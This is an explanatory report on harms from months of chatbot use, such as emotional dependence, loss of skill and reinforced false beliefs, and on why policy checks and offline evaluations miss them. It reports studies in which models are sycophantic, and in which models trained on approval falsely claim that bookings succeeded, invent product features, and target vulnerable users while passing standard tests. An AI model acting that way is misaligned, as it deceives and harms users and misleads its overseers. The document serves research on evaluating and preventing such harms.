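# Harms from long-term use of AI systems that pass policy checks and offline evaluations

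## What these harms are and how AI systems are checked before release

People who talk to an AI assistant for weeks or months can end up worse off even if every reply followed the developer's rules. AI assistants, or chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on language models, which are software that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more text. Developers test their models before release, but most of the tests examine what the model writes rather than what happens to the people who read it.

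Ruth, an invented user, moves to a new city and opens an assistant every evening for six months. In the first week she asks for help with an awkward email to her manager, and the draft is good. Later she describes a quarrel with her sister, and the assistant replies that her hurt makes sense and suggests a calm way to raise the matter. She reads twenty replies an evening, about 3,600 in all, and a reviewer who checked any one of them would find it polite, accurate and within the rules. By the end of the six months, Ruth no longer rings her sister, cannot write to her manager without the assistant, and panics when the service goes down for an afternoon.

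*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a college student uses an AI companion daily for several months. The paper calls the result an interaction harm, meaning harm that develops through repeated exchanges between a person and an AI system and may not be visible in any single reply. Like Ruth, the student is hypothetical. The paper argues for a new kind of test, and how many such students exist is a separate, empirical question.

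### Kinds of interaction harm

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists ten effects of prolonged chatbot use and gives a reason why each appears or worsens only over time. Most of these effects fit under five headings: emotional harm, emotional dependence, reinforced false beliefs, loss of skill and erosion of trust.

Emotional harm is the broadest of these harms. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) counts as harm any effect on a person's emotional life that sets back their wellbeing, undermines their emotional autonomy or impairs their ability to manage their own feelings, whether or not they recognise it as harm. Because of the last clause, a user can be harmed even if she reports being happy, as Ruth might well do. Somebody else then has to judge for her whether she has been harmed, so a study that relies on the clause needs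 some measure beyond her own opinion of the assistant, such as a loneliness questionnaire or a clinician's assessment.

Emotional dependence means needing the AI system for emotional support and being distressed without it. OpenAI tests for something close to this, which it calls "emotional reliance". *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says this category covers signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, but not healthy engagement. Ifländer and colleagues suggest how dependence might damage relationships. Dealing with other people involves friction, misunderstanding and repair, which developers typically design emotionally responsive systems to minimize. Someone who gets used to such a system may find people harder to put up with. That would also harm people like Ruth's sister, who never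 used the product. This is a conjecture that experiments can test.

False beliefs grow stronger partly through sycophancy, which Anthropic describes as a tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. One unwarranted affirmation may do little, but the problem starts when the user returns with the belief slightly firmer and the model affirms it again. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, and note that models handle the same content safely in brief exchanges. A model can also reinforce a false belief without flattering the user. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of someone who has not slept for two nights, has concluded that they are invincible and says they can drive around the clock. OpenAI wrote at the time that ChatGPT might explore the idea with curiosity and so subtly reinforce it.

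Loss of skill follows from overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output or delegating to it more than its reliability justifies. Skills decay gradually without practice, so the loss doesn't show in any single session. Delegation is harmful only when the person still needs the skill, for instance because the system is unavailable, or because it is wrong and they can no longer tell.

Trust erosion is the loss of warranted trust in the system, in other people or in one's own judgement. It is the opposite of overreliance, though one can lead to the other. A user who discovers that an assistant has spent months agreeing with everything she told it has good reason to doubt it. She may then start to doubt even the sound decisions she made with its help. Mitchell and colleagues list excessive trust but not trust erosion.

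This report does not cover deliberate misuse or single dangerous answers. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish users who set out to hurt others, for example by planning a biological attack, from users who are harmed during ordinary use, for example by leaning on an empathetic model and putting off professional help. A single reply that gives instructions for self-harm is extremely serious, but a test of single replies can in principle catch it.

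Long-term use can also help people. OpenAI believes that ChatGPT can offer a supportive space for working through feelings and can point people towards friends, family or a professional. OpenAI is describing its own product, and trial evidence would be stronger. Still, someone who practises French with an assistant every evening for six months has the same pattern of use as Ruth, so hours of use cannot count as harm on their own.

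### How developers train a chat model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training sequence. The developer starts with a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. The developer then fine-tunes it to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, each response is rated, and the developer updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely.

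The ratings come from reward signals, scores that make some kinds of reply more likely when a developer trains on them. OpenAI combines several signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave. The signals' relative weights matter a great deal. A thumbs-down from a user usually means something went wrong, but OpenAI concedes that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

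Each of these signals applies to a single response. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning for language models accounts only for people's immediate preferences. OpenAI's description is consistent with that criticism because it includes no measure of how the user is doing six months later. A model could score highly on every signal and still lead to the same outcome for Ruth.

### What the checks before release measure

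A policy check tests whether a reply breaks the developer's written rules on content or behaviour. OpenAI's main score of this kind is the share of replies that contain nothing its policies disallow, as graded by another language model. In October 2025, OpenAI created such a test for replies that violate its policies on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The test does not measure whether any user has become dependent.

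Developers run many policy checks as offline evaluations, which test a system before release on prepared prompts or conversations, without ordinary users. Other offline evaluations cover mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI builds its safety tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so a 5% failure rate on such a test does not mean that 5% of everyday chats go wrong. Developers publish many of these results in documents called system cards.

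An offline evaluation can be single-turn, with one prompt and one reply, or multi-turn, with a conversation of many exchanges. Anthropic used both in its July 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5, which also covered user wellbeing. Even a long multi-turn test usually covers one session (an uninterrupted conversation) or at most a few. Long-term use consists of many sessions, and the time between them can affect how a user's messages should be interpreted. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who shows signs of poor mental health ten times. This may be curiosity about the topic if it happens within one conversation, but it may indicate something more dangerous if it is spread over ten weekly sessions, even though the amount of text is about the same.

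In red teaming, testers inside or outside the company act as attackers and try to provoke bad output. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that when safety evaluations do involve people or several turns, they often take this form and assume a malicious user, which Ruth is not.

Developers also ask their own experts to try a new model. In trials that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk to the model and judge whether it feels helpful, respectful and in keeping with the Model Spec. These trials can find problems that nobody thought to write a test for. However, frequent updates leave little room for trials as long as six months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

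Finally, in an A/B test, the developer gives some real users the new version while others keep the old one, then compares ratings and usage. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Of all these checks, only the A/B test involves ordinary users using the model for their own purposes, and it measures whether they like the model and how they use it. Ruth counts as a success by that standard because she comes back every evening.

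A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. A mathematics test, for instance, has reasonable construct validity for mathematical ability. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that static tests have three limits. One is that current evaluations lack construct validity for interaction harms, because they measure the model's output rather than its effect on the person. For example, finding manipulative language in a reply does not show that the reply changed anyone's decision.

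### Four ways a harmful system can pass

A system that harms some of its long-term users can pass these checks for four reasons, and each needs a different fix.

A harmful behaviour may pass a policy check because the policy permits it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the company applies stricter thresholds to users it believes to be under 18 than to adults in several areas, including emotional reliance. It also trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for their real relationships. A reply that fails the test for a 17-year-old can therefore pass for an 18-year-old. Looser rules for adults are defensible because adults are entitled to choices that children are not, and because a stricter rule would also restrict the many people whom the behaviour does not hurt. But testing a model against a policy cannot show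 whether the policy is too loose. Ifländer and colleagues note more broadly that much of the harm they review comes from systems working as designed.

A policy may also discourage a behaviour that nobody tests for. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when the company released a markedly sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but no release test tracked the problem. An untested behaviour is easier to deal with than a permitted one because the developer already accepts that it is wrong and only needs a way to detect it, though it is hard to think of the right test before the problem appears among users. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard safety testing.

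A safeguard may also work in short conversations but weaken in long ones. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions their intent, but after many messages over a long period, give an answer that violates its safeguards. The bad reply appears late in the conversation, so only a long enough test can find it.

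Cumulative harm is the hardest to catch because each reply is harmless on its own and the harm comes only from their combined effect. Longer tests help less than one might expect, because they are still scored message by message. For its August 2026 release, OpenAI tested long conversations using simulated users, which are language models that play a person and respond to what the tested model writes, so that no real person is exposed. OpenAI grades every reply in these conversations, whereas its standard tests grade only the last. The score is the share of messages that violate no policy, so a conversation made up entirely of permitted messages scores 100 per cent even if it would have harmed a real person. Simulated users also have no lives outside the conversation, so the tests cannot detect effects such as a person losing touch with family.

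Finding cumulative harm requires measuring people, and the natural design is a longitudinal study, which measures the same people repeatedly over weeks, months or years. Researchers who compare two groups in such a study often report an effect size, d, which is the difference between the group averages in units of standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals vary). They usually call a d of 0.2 small. Averages can hide large harms to a few people. If two users in every hundred got worse by two standard deviations and the other ninety-eight did not change, d would be about 0.04, and a simple two-group experiment would need nearly 10,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

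## Why tests of single replies miss harm that builds up

In most safety tests of language models, a tester sends a prompt, collects the reply and scores it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that such tests miss interaction harms because they are static, treat all users as one "universal" user, and measure the model's output rather than its effect on people.

### Tests without a conversation

A test is static if it scores fixed inputs and outputs in isolation, whether people or software do the scoring. An automated test can count as interactive if it follows a conversation as it develops and its designers have checked the results on real users. Ibrahim and colleagues give hiring as an example of what static tests miss. One slightly biased answer about a job candidate may change nothing, but a manager who reads such answers for months may start to choose different people.

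Some behaviours also tend to appear only once a conversation is under way. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduced AnthroBench, a test for 14 behaviours that may lead people to see a model as human, such as claiming to have feelings or a body. In conversations of five exchanges, at least half of the first appearances of nine of these behaviours came after the first reply, where a single-turn test would have missed them. This is partly because five replies give a model five chances to show a behaviour. If a behaviour turned up at random in one reply out of five, about 70% of its first appearances would still come after the first reply. The researchers also found that one such behaviour made another more likely in the next reply. That is better evidence that the conversation itself matters, although some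 topics, such as childhood memories, would probably draw out several such replies anyway.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) reports that most benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, still use a single-turn format. It cites an experiment in which 15 leading models did about 39% worse on average when they received the same instructions over several messages instead of in one. The experiment measured task performance, not harm, but it suggests that a score from one exchange can be a poor guide to a whole conversation.

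### One user standing in for everyone

Test prompts usually come from researchers or paid online workers. Ibrahim and colleagues accept controlled prompts as a necessary starting point, but argue that testers who rely on them implicitly assume everyone uses a model the same way. Real users differ in expertise and state of mind, and models adapt to them. For example, they cite evidence that a model's willingness to answer a dangerous question can depend on who seems to be asking.

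In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the safety of a reply depends on the user. They collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another language model rate its safety from 1 to 7. The model rated each reply for a generic user, then again after reading a profile of a particular person. Professionals with experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles. The same replies scored about 5 (safe) for the generic user but about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable people, who might be ill, in debt and isolated at once. For people with few vulnerabilities, the generic score was slightly too low, if anything.

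The researchers also tested whether users could get safer advice by telling the model about themselves. They added up to five personal facts to each prompt, but neither the facts that users said they would mention nor those that professionals considered most relevant closed the gap. The exact scores deserve little weight, because no panel of human experts checked the judge's ratings, and a judge given details of someone's debts might give almost any advice a lower score. Still, the same habit is unlikely to carry the same risk for everyone. Talking to an assistant every evening is probably less risky for someone with a full social life than for someone who, like Ruth, has just moved to a new city.

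### What the model writes and what the reader does

The remaining problem is construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India to test whether a model that uses more manipulative language also has more influence. Some participants discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had covert instructions to argue for one side and, for part of this group, to use manipulative techniques. A control group read information cards that leaned the same way.

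The researchers counted the manipulative cues in the model's replies. They also measured how far participants changed their beliefs and whether they would act on them, including with money. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict its success. A developer who found few cues therefore could not conclude that the model would have little influence. Each participant had only one conversation, so the experiments can't show whether the count would predict influence better over months.

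Tests for sycophancy have a similar gap. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reviews studies that measure sycophancy and finds only one that used human raters. Those raters judged the model's overall performance, not whether its replies seemed sycophantic.

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a randomised trial of medical advice. Their results give a rough idea of how much the test setup can affect accuracy. The models identified the right condition 95% of the time when they received complete case descriptions written by doctors. Accuracy fell to 83% when patients wrote the queries, and to 64% when the queries came over several messages. People who consulted the models and made the final decision themselves were right only 34% of the time, no better than people without a model.

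Better benchmarks could address the first 31 points of that drop, because testers can collect realistic queries and longer conversations. Raman and colleagues argue that no benchmark alone could address the other 30, because those depend on what people do with the answer. They warn that the breakdown is approximate and may not apply elsewhere. The trial also concerned medical accuracy, not harm from long-term use. But emotional dependence and lost skills are changes in people, so better prompts alone are unlikely to detect them either.

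### Ten signs of distress in one evening or over ten weeks

Mitchell and colleagues argue that evaluators need to distinguish between the number of words in a conversation and the number of days it spans. They borrow this idea from the study of narrative, which separates the space a story takes up on the page from the time that passes within it. In their example, ten signs of distress may mean something more serious when they come once a week than when they all come in one evening.

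If a transcript has no dates, nobody who scores it can tell these cases apart. Adding dates may not be enough when a language model does the scoring. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models failed to track the passage of time even when the text gave exact times, though newer models may do better. Dates also don't establish what the messages mean, since ten weekly mentions could also come from someone who is recovering and uses the assistant as a diary.

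A long conversation can change how the model behaves, for example by weakening its safeguards after many messages, while the passage of time changes the user, who over six months may lose a job, make new friends or want something different from the assistant. A tester can reasonably treat the user's goals and personality as fixed during a single session, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that this assumption fails over months. They also warn that a user who never mentions distress may still be distressed, so the harm may not appear even in a complete, dated record of the user's messages.

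### An invented example of compounding

In this example, which uses invented numbers, Daniel reads 30 replies a day from an assistant for 180 days, or 5,400 in all. At the start, when something troubles him, he has a 10% chance of confiding in the assistant and a 90% chance of confiding in a friend. The odds that he chooses the assistant (the chance that he does divided by the chance that he doesn't) therefore start at 10/90, or 1 to 9. Each reply raises these odds by 0.02%.

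After *n* replies, the odds are 1/9 × 1.0002ⁿ. One reply moves the chance from 10% to about 10.002%, a change too small for Daniel to notice. After 5,400 replies, the odds have almost tripled to about 0.33, or a chance of about 25%. Ifländer and colleagues argue that long-term harm differs in kind from harm in a single reply, partly because how long it takes affects whether the person can perceive it at all.

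Now suppose that researchers want to detect the effect by comparing people who use this assistant with people who use a version without the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances in the two groups. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a difference half as large requires about four times as many people.

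| Length of use | Replies | Chance of confiding in the assistant | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 1 | 10.002% | 4.4 billion |
| One day | 30 | 10.05% | 4.8 million |
| Four weeks | 840 | 11.6% | 5,800 |
| Six months | 5,400 | 25% | 100 |

A test of single replies would need two groups of 4.4 billion people, which is more than are alive. A test of one full day of conversation would still need millions, so using longer sessions would not solve the problem. Even a four-week trial would need thousands of people to find an effect that a six-month trial could find with about 200 in total.

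The example assumes that every reply has the same proportional effect on the odds and that the effects compound without wearing off. The compounding matters little, since Daniel would still end up at about 20% if each reply added the same 0.0018 percentage points. Whether the effects last matters much more. If Daniel grew used to the assistant, so that each day's replies had 2% less effect than the previous day's, he would end up at about 13%. If time with friends undid 5% of the accumulated shift in his log odds each day, his chance would level off at about 11%, however long he went on using the assistant.

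The example also assumes that everyone responds as Daniel does. Suppose instead that only one user in ten is affected, but ten times as strongly, at 0.2% per reply. After six months, those users would be almost certain to confide in the assistant, and the other nine in ten would not have changed. The average would be about 19%, lower than in the original example, even though the effect on some users would be far worse.

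The example is not evidence that real assistants have this effect. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that repeated reassurance, among other things, may gradually narrow a person's perspective without any single clearly harmful event. But it presents this as a mechanism to investigate and does not assume that repeated use is harmful. Confiding in an assistant need not be harmful, particularly for someone who would otherwise have told nobody.

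Such mechanisms take time to investigate, and Mitchell and colleagues find drawbacks in every method. Randomised trials can isolate a cause, but they typically last only weeks, participants drop out, and people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording them. Records of ordinary use capture more natural behaviour but can't establish causes by themselves. Conversations with simulated users tend to become unrealistic over long periods.

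### When a test of single replies is enough

A test of single replies can be enough when the content itself is harmful, as with illegal material. It could also work for harm that builds up, if long-term research has first linked that harm to something the model says. The figure of 4.4 billion people is for measuring how one reply affects its readers. Counting how often a model does something requires a far smaller sample. Suppose a six-month trial had found that people in Daniel's position confide less in their friends because the assistant keeps telling them that it is always there for them. A developer could then collect a few thousand replies from each new model and count how many contain that message. Doctors use blood pressure in much the same way. A reading takes a minute, and it helps them estimate the risk of a stroke because researchers followed large numbers of people for years.

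Ibrahim and colleagues give essentially this answer. They suggest that once experiments on people have established that a pattern in a model's behaviour leads to some effect, developers can look for the pattern with an efficient static test. They cite AnthroBench as support. To validate it, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes to one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted to show either many or few of the humanlike behaviours. Those who talked to the more humanlike version rated it as more human, at an average of 4 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the other version. They were also somewhat more likely to describe it in language that people normally use for a person.

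That is good evidence that the test tracks how human a model seems, but it is meant to support a claim about harm. Someone can find an assistant humanlike for 20 minutes without becoming dependent on it over the following months. The experiment also compared two deliberately different versions of one model, so it is weaker evidence on whether small differences between ordinary models matter.

The same limitation applies to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which presents a measure for both human and automated raters. In all four of its studies, models prompted to be highly sycophantic scored higher on every part of the scale. However, the excitement part was associated with positive perceptions of the model, while the obsequiousness part was not. A developer who trained a model to lower its total score might therefore remove something people like without removing whatever harms them,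 if anything does. ImpactBench covers many more behaviours, but Archiwaranguprok and colleagues leave relating them to validated outcomes in people to future work.

Another shortcut is to estimate a user's state from their messages instead of a questionnaire. Mitchell and colleagues consider this a useful starting point, but a weak approximation that may not hold in other contexts.

Akbulut and colleagues say that developers could use manipulative cues as a measure before release if the cues were strongly associated with changes in people. Their experiments did not find a consistent link. Results also differed between topics and countries, so a link that holds for financial advice in Britain may not hold for health advice in India. Researchers would therefore have to check each behaviour separately, in the settings where people use the model.

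For Daniel's assistant, such a check would mean a six-month trial of two versions that differ only in the suspected behaviour. The developer might well replace both versions before the trial ended. The result would still be useful if people responded to the behaviour the same way whichever model produced it. A shorter trial on the new model could test whether they do, but with the invented numbers above, even a four-week trial would need about 5,800 people in each group.

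## Theoretical models of how repeated use can lead to harm

Daniel's example assumed that every reply nudges him towards the assistant. Theorists try to explain why replies would push users in a harmful direction, and why the pushes would add up instead of cancelling out. They have modelled false beliefs in the most detail, but have also studied what happens when developers train a model on users' approval, and how a long relationship changes what a user wants.

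### A rational user and a chatbot that agrees

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are dangerous. The user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning she assigns a probability to each answer and revises it exactly as much as the evidence warrants. In each round she voices an opinion, the bot looks up two relevant facts and reports one, and she updates her belief. Her chance of voicing an opinion equals her confidence in it, so if she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 60% chance of saying so.

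With probability π, the bot is sycophantic and reports whatever fact, true or invented, best supports the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it is impartial and truthfully reports one of the two facts, chosen at random. The sycophantic choice depends only on her latest message, not on a plan to convince her of anything.

The user updates with Bayes' rule:

new odds of "dangerous" = old odds × P(report if dangerous) / P(report if safe)

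In the simulations, a fact points to danger with probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. A report that points to danger therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5, and a report that points to safety divides them by 1.5. Suppose that vaccines are in fact safe, that she starts at 50%, and that the bot is always sycophantic. If she voices a worry in each of the first three rounds, her belief changes like this:

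| Round | Chance that she voices the worry | Odds after the reply | Belief that vaccines are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |

The chance that the first three reports all point to danger is about 21% with the sycophantic bot, compared with about 6% with an impartial one. It is higher because each sycophantic reply makes her surer, so she voices the worry more often and gets more support for it. Once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety, she is over 99% sure of something false.

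The user's arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumes that the bot picks facts at random. Its reports partly reflect her own opinion, so she counts that opinion as new evidence every time it comes back to her.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This happened in half of the conversations with a bot that was always sycophantic, and almost never with an impartial one. Even a bot that was sycophantic in 10% of its replies led users to false certainty significantly more often than an impartial one. A bot that made random claims at the same rate also misled users, but less often, so the feedback loop adds to the harm that falsehoods cause on their own.

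Chandra and colleagues found that a sycophantic bot restricted to true statements misled fewer users than one that could invent facts, but the share of users it misled still rose as it became more sycophantic. In their model, when the user voices a worry, an impartial bot reports a fact that points to danger 40% of the time. The sycophantic bot can choose between two facts, and at least one of them points to danger 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). The user therefore hears more support for her worry than evidence against it, even though every report is true.

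Another simulated user was warned that the bot might be sycophantic and estimated from its replies how often it was. The warning made false certainty much less common, especially with very sycophantic bots, which users quickly recognised. But when the bot was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of its replies, false certainty was still more common than with an impartial bot. Also restricting the bot to true statements didn't remove the effect. Warned users were more vulnerable to the truthful bot than to the one that invented facts, probably because selective truths make sycophancy harder to detect.

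Still, the risk to warned users in this model is small. A Bayesian who starts at 50% and whose assumptions are correct will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time. The warned user's assumptions are correct on average across levels of sycophancy, so her rate can exceed that limit at some levels but not overall. Chandra and colleagues argue that small rates matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

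### Do people treat agreement as evidence?

The result for unwarned users assumes that people treat the bot's replies as independent evidence. The model also leaves out doctors, newspapers and friends, any of which might correct a false belief. It would count against the theory if people usually discounted a chatbot that kept agreeing with them, or if a chatbot that made random errors produced as many firm false beliefs. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

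*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested a similar model on people. In this model, the chatbot produces examples that fit the user's current guess, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample. Each user grows more confident in their initial guess, although the average belief across many users does not change.

Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a set like 8-10-12 also fits the wrong guess "numbers that increase by two". When the chatbot showed random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in its default state, 5.9% did. Confidence rose by about 5 points out of 100 with the default model and fell by about 57 points with the random sets, which often contradicted people's guesses.

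This supports the assumption, because people treated a biased selection of examples as confirmation. A version with instructions to be enthusiastic and validating did no worse than the default (11.8% found the rule), so the choice of examples may matter more than the praise. But the typical participant spent about five minutes on a puzzle with nothing at stake, which is very different from months of conversation about a marriage or an illness. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examined real delusional conversations and found that a model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot.

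Theorists also disagree about how risk increases with sycophancy. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the risk to unwarned users rises steadily, starting at low levels of sycophancy. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) proposes a critical threshold, above which a user's opinion can switch between two stable states, one of them delusional. If such a threshold exists, a developer could prevent most of the harm by keeping sycophancy below it. Otherwise, every reduction would help somewhat, but no level above zero would be safe.

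### What training on approval rewards

Chandra and colleagues assume the bot is sycophantic. Training can produce sycophancy if the replies users approve of now differ from the ones that benefit them later.

In an early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful replies. In one setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and approved of replies that encouraged it. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model earned approval by claiming the booking had gone through. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds of training, even though the starting model had already had safety training.

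In a later version of the first setting, only 2% of users approved of harmful replies. The trained model could recognise these users from their messages and background, and it encouraged them while behaving normally with the rest. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have released it.

Mixing ordinary safety data into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the total. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and instead started talking users out of the trip.

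The experiment shows that training a model on user approval can lead it to harm a small group of users if those users reward the harmful replies and reveal who they are. It does not show how many real users do either. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training on longer ones of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce significantly more harm.

Later work has explained more precisely when approval has this effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the ratings come from a reward model that has learned people's preferences. They asked when this makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In the simplest case, all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies earn another. The result is then

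odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(β × reward gap)

where exp(x) is e (about 2.72) to the power x, β measures how strongly training favours high rewards, and the reward gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting.

If a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before training and the gap is 0.5, it will agree 41% of the time after training with β = 1, and 76% with β = 4. If correcting the user receives a higher average reward than agreeing, the gap is negative and the same training makes the model less sycophantic. If the model never agrees with the false belief, there is no agreement for training to amplify. The theory's prediction therefore depends on the sign of the gap, which developers can measure. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, gaps in favour of agreement were common and predicted the direction in which the model's behaviour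 changed. However, real rewards vary among agreeing replies and among correcting ones, and under strong optimisation a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can outweigh an average that favours correction.

A rater can in principle check a false claim at once, but many harms appear only after the user has acted on a reply. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this delay using a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products and a simulated customer who had to rely on its replies. They trained one version of the assistant on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated purchase. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's actual benefit fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. With delayed ratings, both satisfaction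 and benefit rose. Training on delayed ratings also did better in a study with human participants.

The explanation assumes that a reply can distort the rater's prediction of the outcome. It would fail if immediate and delayed ratings agreed. Delayed ratings would be harder to use for emotional dependence, because a developer can easily simulate whether a television has the promised resolution, but not how six months of conversation will affect a user like Ruth.

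Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more heart reactions. They chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. In an A/B test with real users, the most strongly optimised version received 28% more hearts than the baseline, with the largest increases in emotional uses such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. That version's helpfulness score was 16% lower.

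These results partly fit the theory, because the approval signal had the most effect where dependence seems most likely, and it made the model somewhat less helpful. But training also made the model say goodbye too often, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on approval therefore doesn't always teach a model to keep people talking. Han and colleagues did not measure dependence or wellbeing, so this test can't show whether users were worse off. OpenAI also added a signal based on user feedback before its sycophantic GPT-4o update. A direct test would follow users of two models for several months, with the models identical except that only one was trained on such a signal. If both groups fared equally well, that would count against approval training as a cause of harm.

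### When use changes what the user wants

Even delayed ratings judge a system by the rater's preferences. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) notes that RLHF generally treats those preferences as stable. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue instead that preferences and perceptions change as a user and an AI system influence each other. Socioaffective alignment is their term for alignment that accounts for this by considering how a system behaves within the social and psychological environment it creates with its user.

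Suppose Ruth would rather talk to her sister than to the assistant in her first week of use, but prefers the assistant after six months. An assistant that follows her preferences will then talk with her every evening, and she will rate it highly. But if using the assistant produced that preference, her satisfaction is weak evidence that the assistant is good for her. This resembles the problem in the belief model, where the user mistakes her own opinion for independent evidence.

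Friends, teachers and novels also change what people want. Someone who practises French every evening may come to prefer French films, and few people would call that harm. A changed preference therefore proves neither harm nor benefit, and judging it requires another standard. Kirk and colleagues propose basic psychological needs, which psychologists often take to include autonomy, competence and connection to others. Ruth seems worse off by that standard, because she can no longer write to her manager without help and has stopped ringing her sister. The standard is harder to apply to people who find company exhausting and are content with an assistant. Overruling them for the sake of a need they say they don't have would be paternalistic, and Kirk and colleagues count the protection of autonomy among the dilemmas to resolve.

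The theory makes the factual claim that use changes preferences. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to use an assistant or not, and asking both groups before and after how they would like to spend a free evening. If the answers changed equally in both groups, satisfaction would be better evidence of benefit than the theory suggests. If use did change preferences, but users still endorsed the change after a month without the assistant, harm would be less likely. It would be worrying if users came to want the assistant more while enjoying it less.

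*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) turns a similar idea into a formal model with five stages. The user starts by treating the system as a tool, then attributes thoughts and feelings to it, adapts her behaviour to its social role, becomes emotionally attached and finally lets it displace other people. After each exchange, her probability of moving to another stage depends on her current stage, her personal profile and the kind of reply she received. A reply that reinforces companionship makes the later stages more likely, while a protective reply makes a return to an earlier one more likely.

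In simulations where protective replies had only a weak effect, a system that planned several replies ahead reduced harm compared with simpler safeguards and was nearly as useful. The result assumes that users go through the stages in this order and that what happens next depends only on their current stage, not on how long they have been in it. The model also measures time in exchanges instead of days. It would need to change if long-term records showed that people often withdrew from friends without first becoming attached to the assistant, or that the time between conversations strongly affected what happened next.

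### Memory and personalisation

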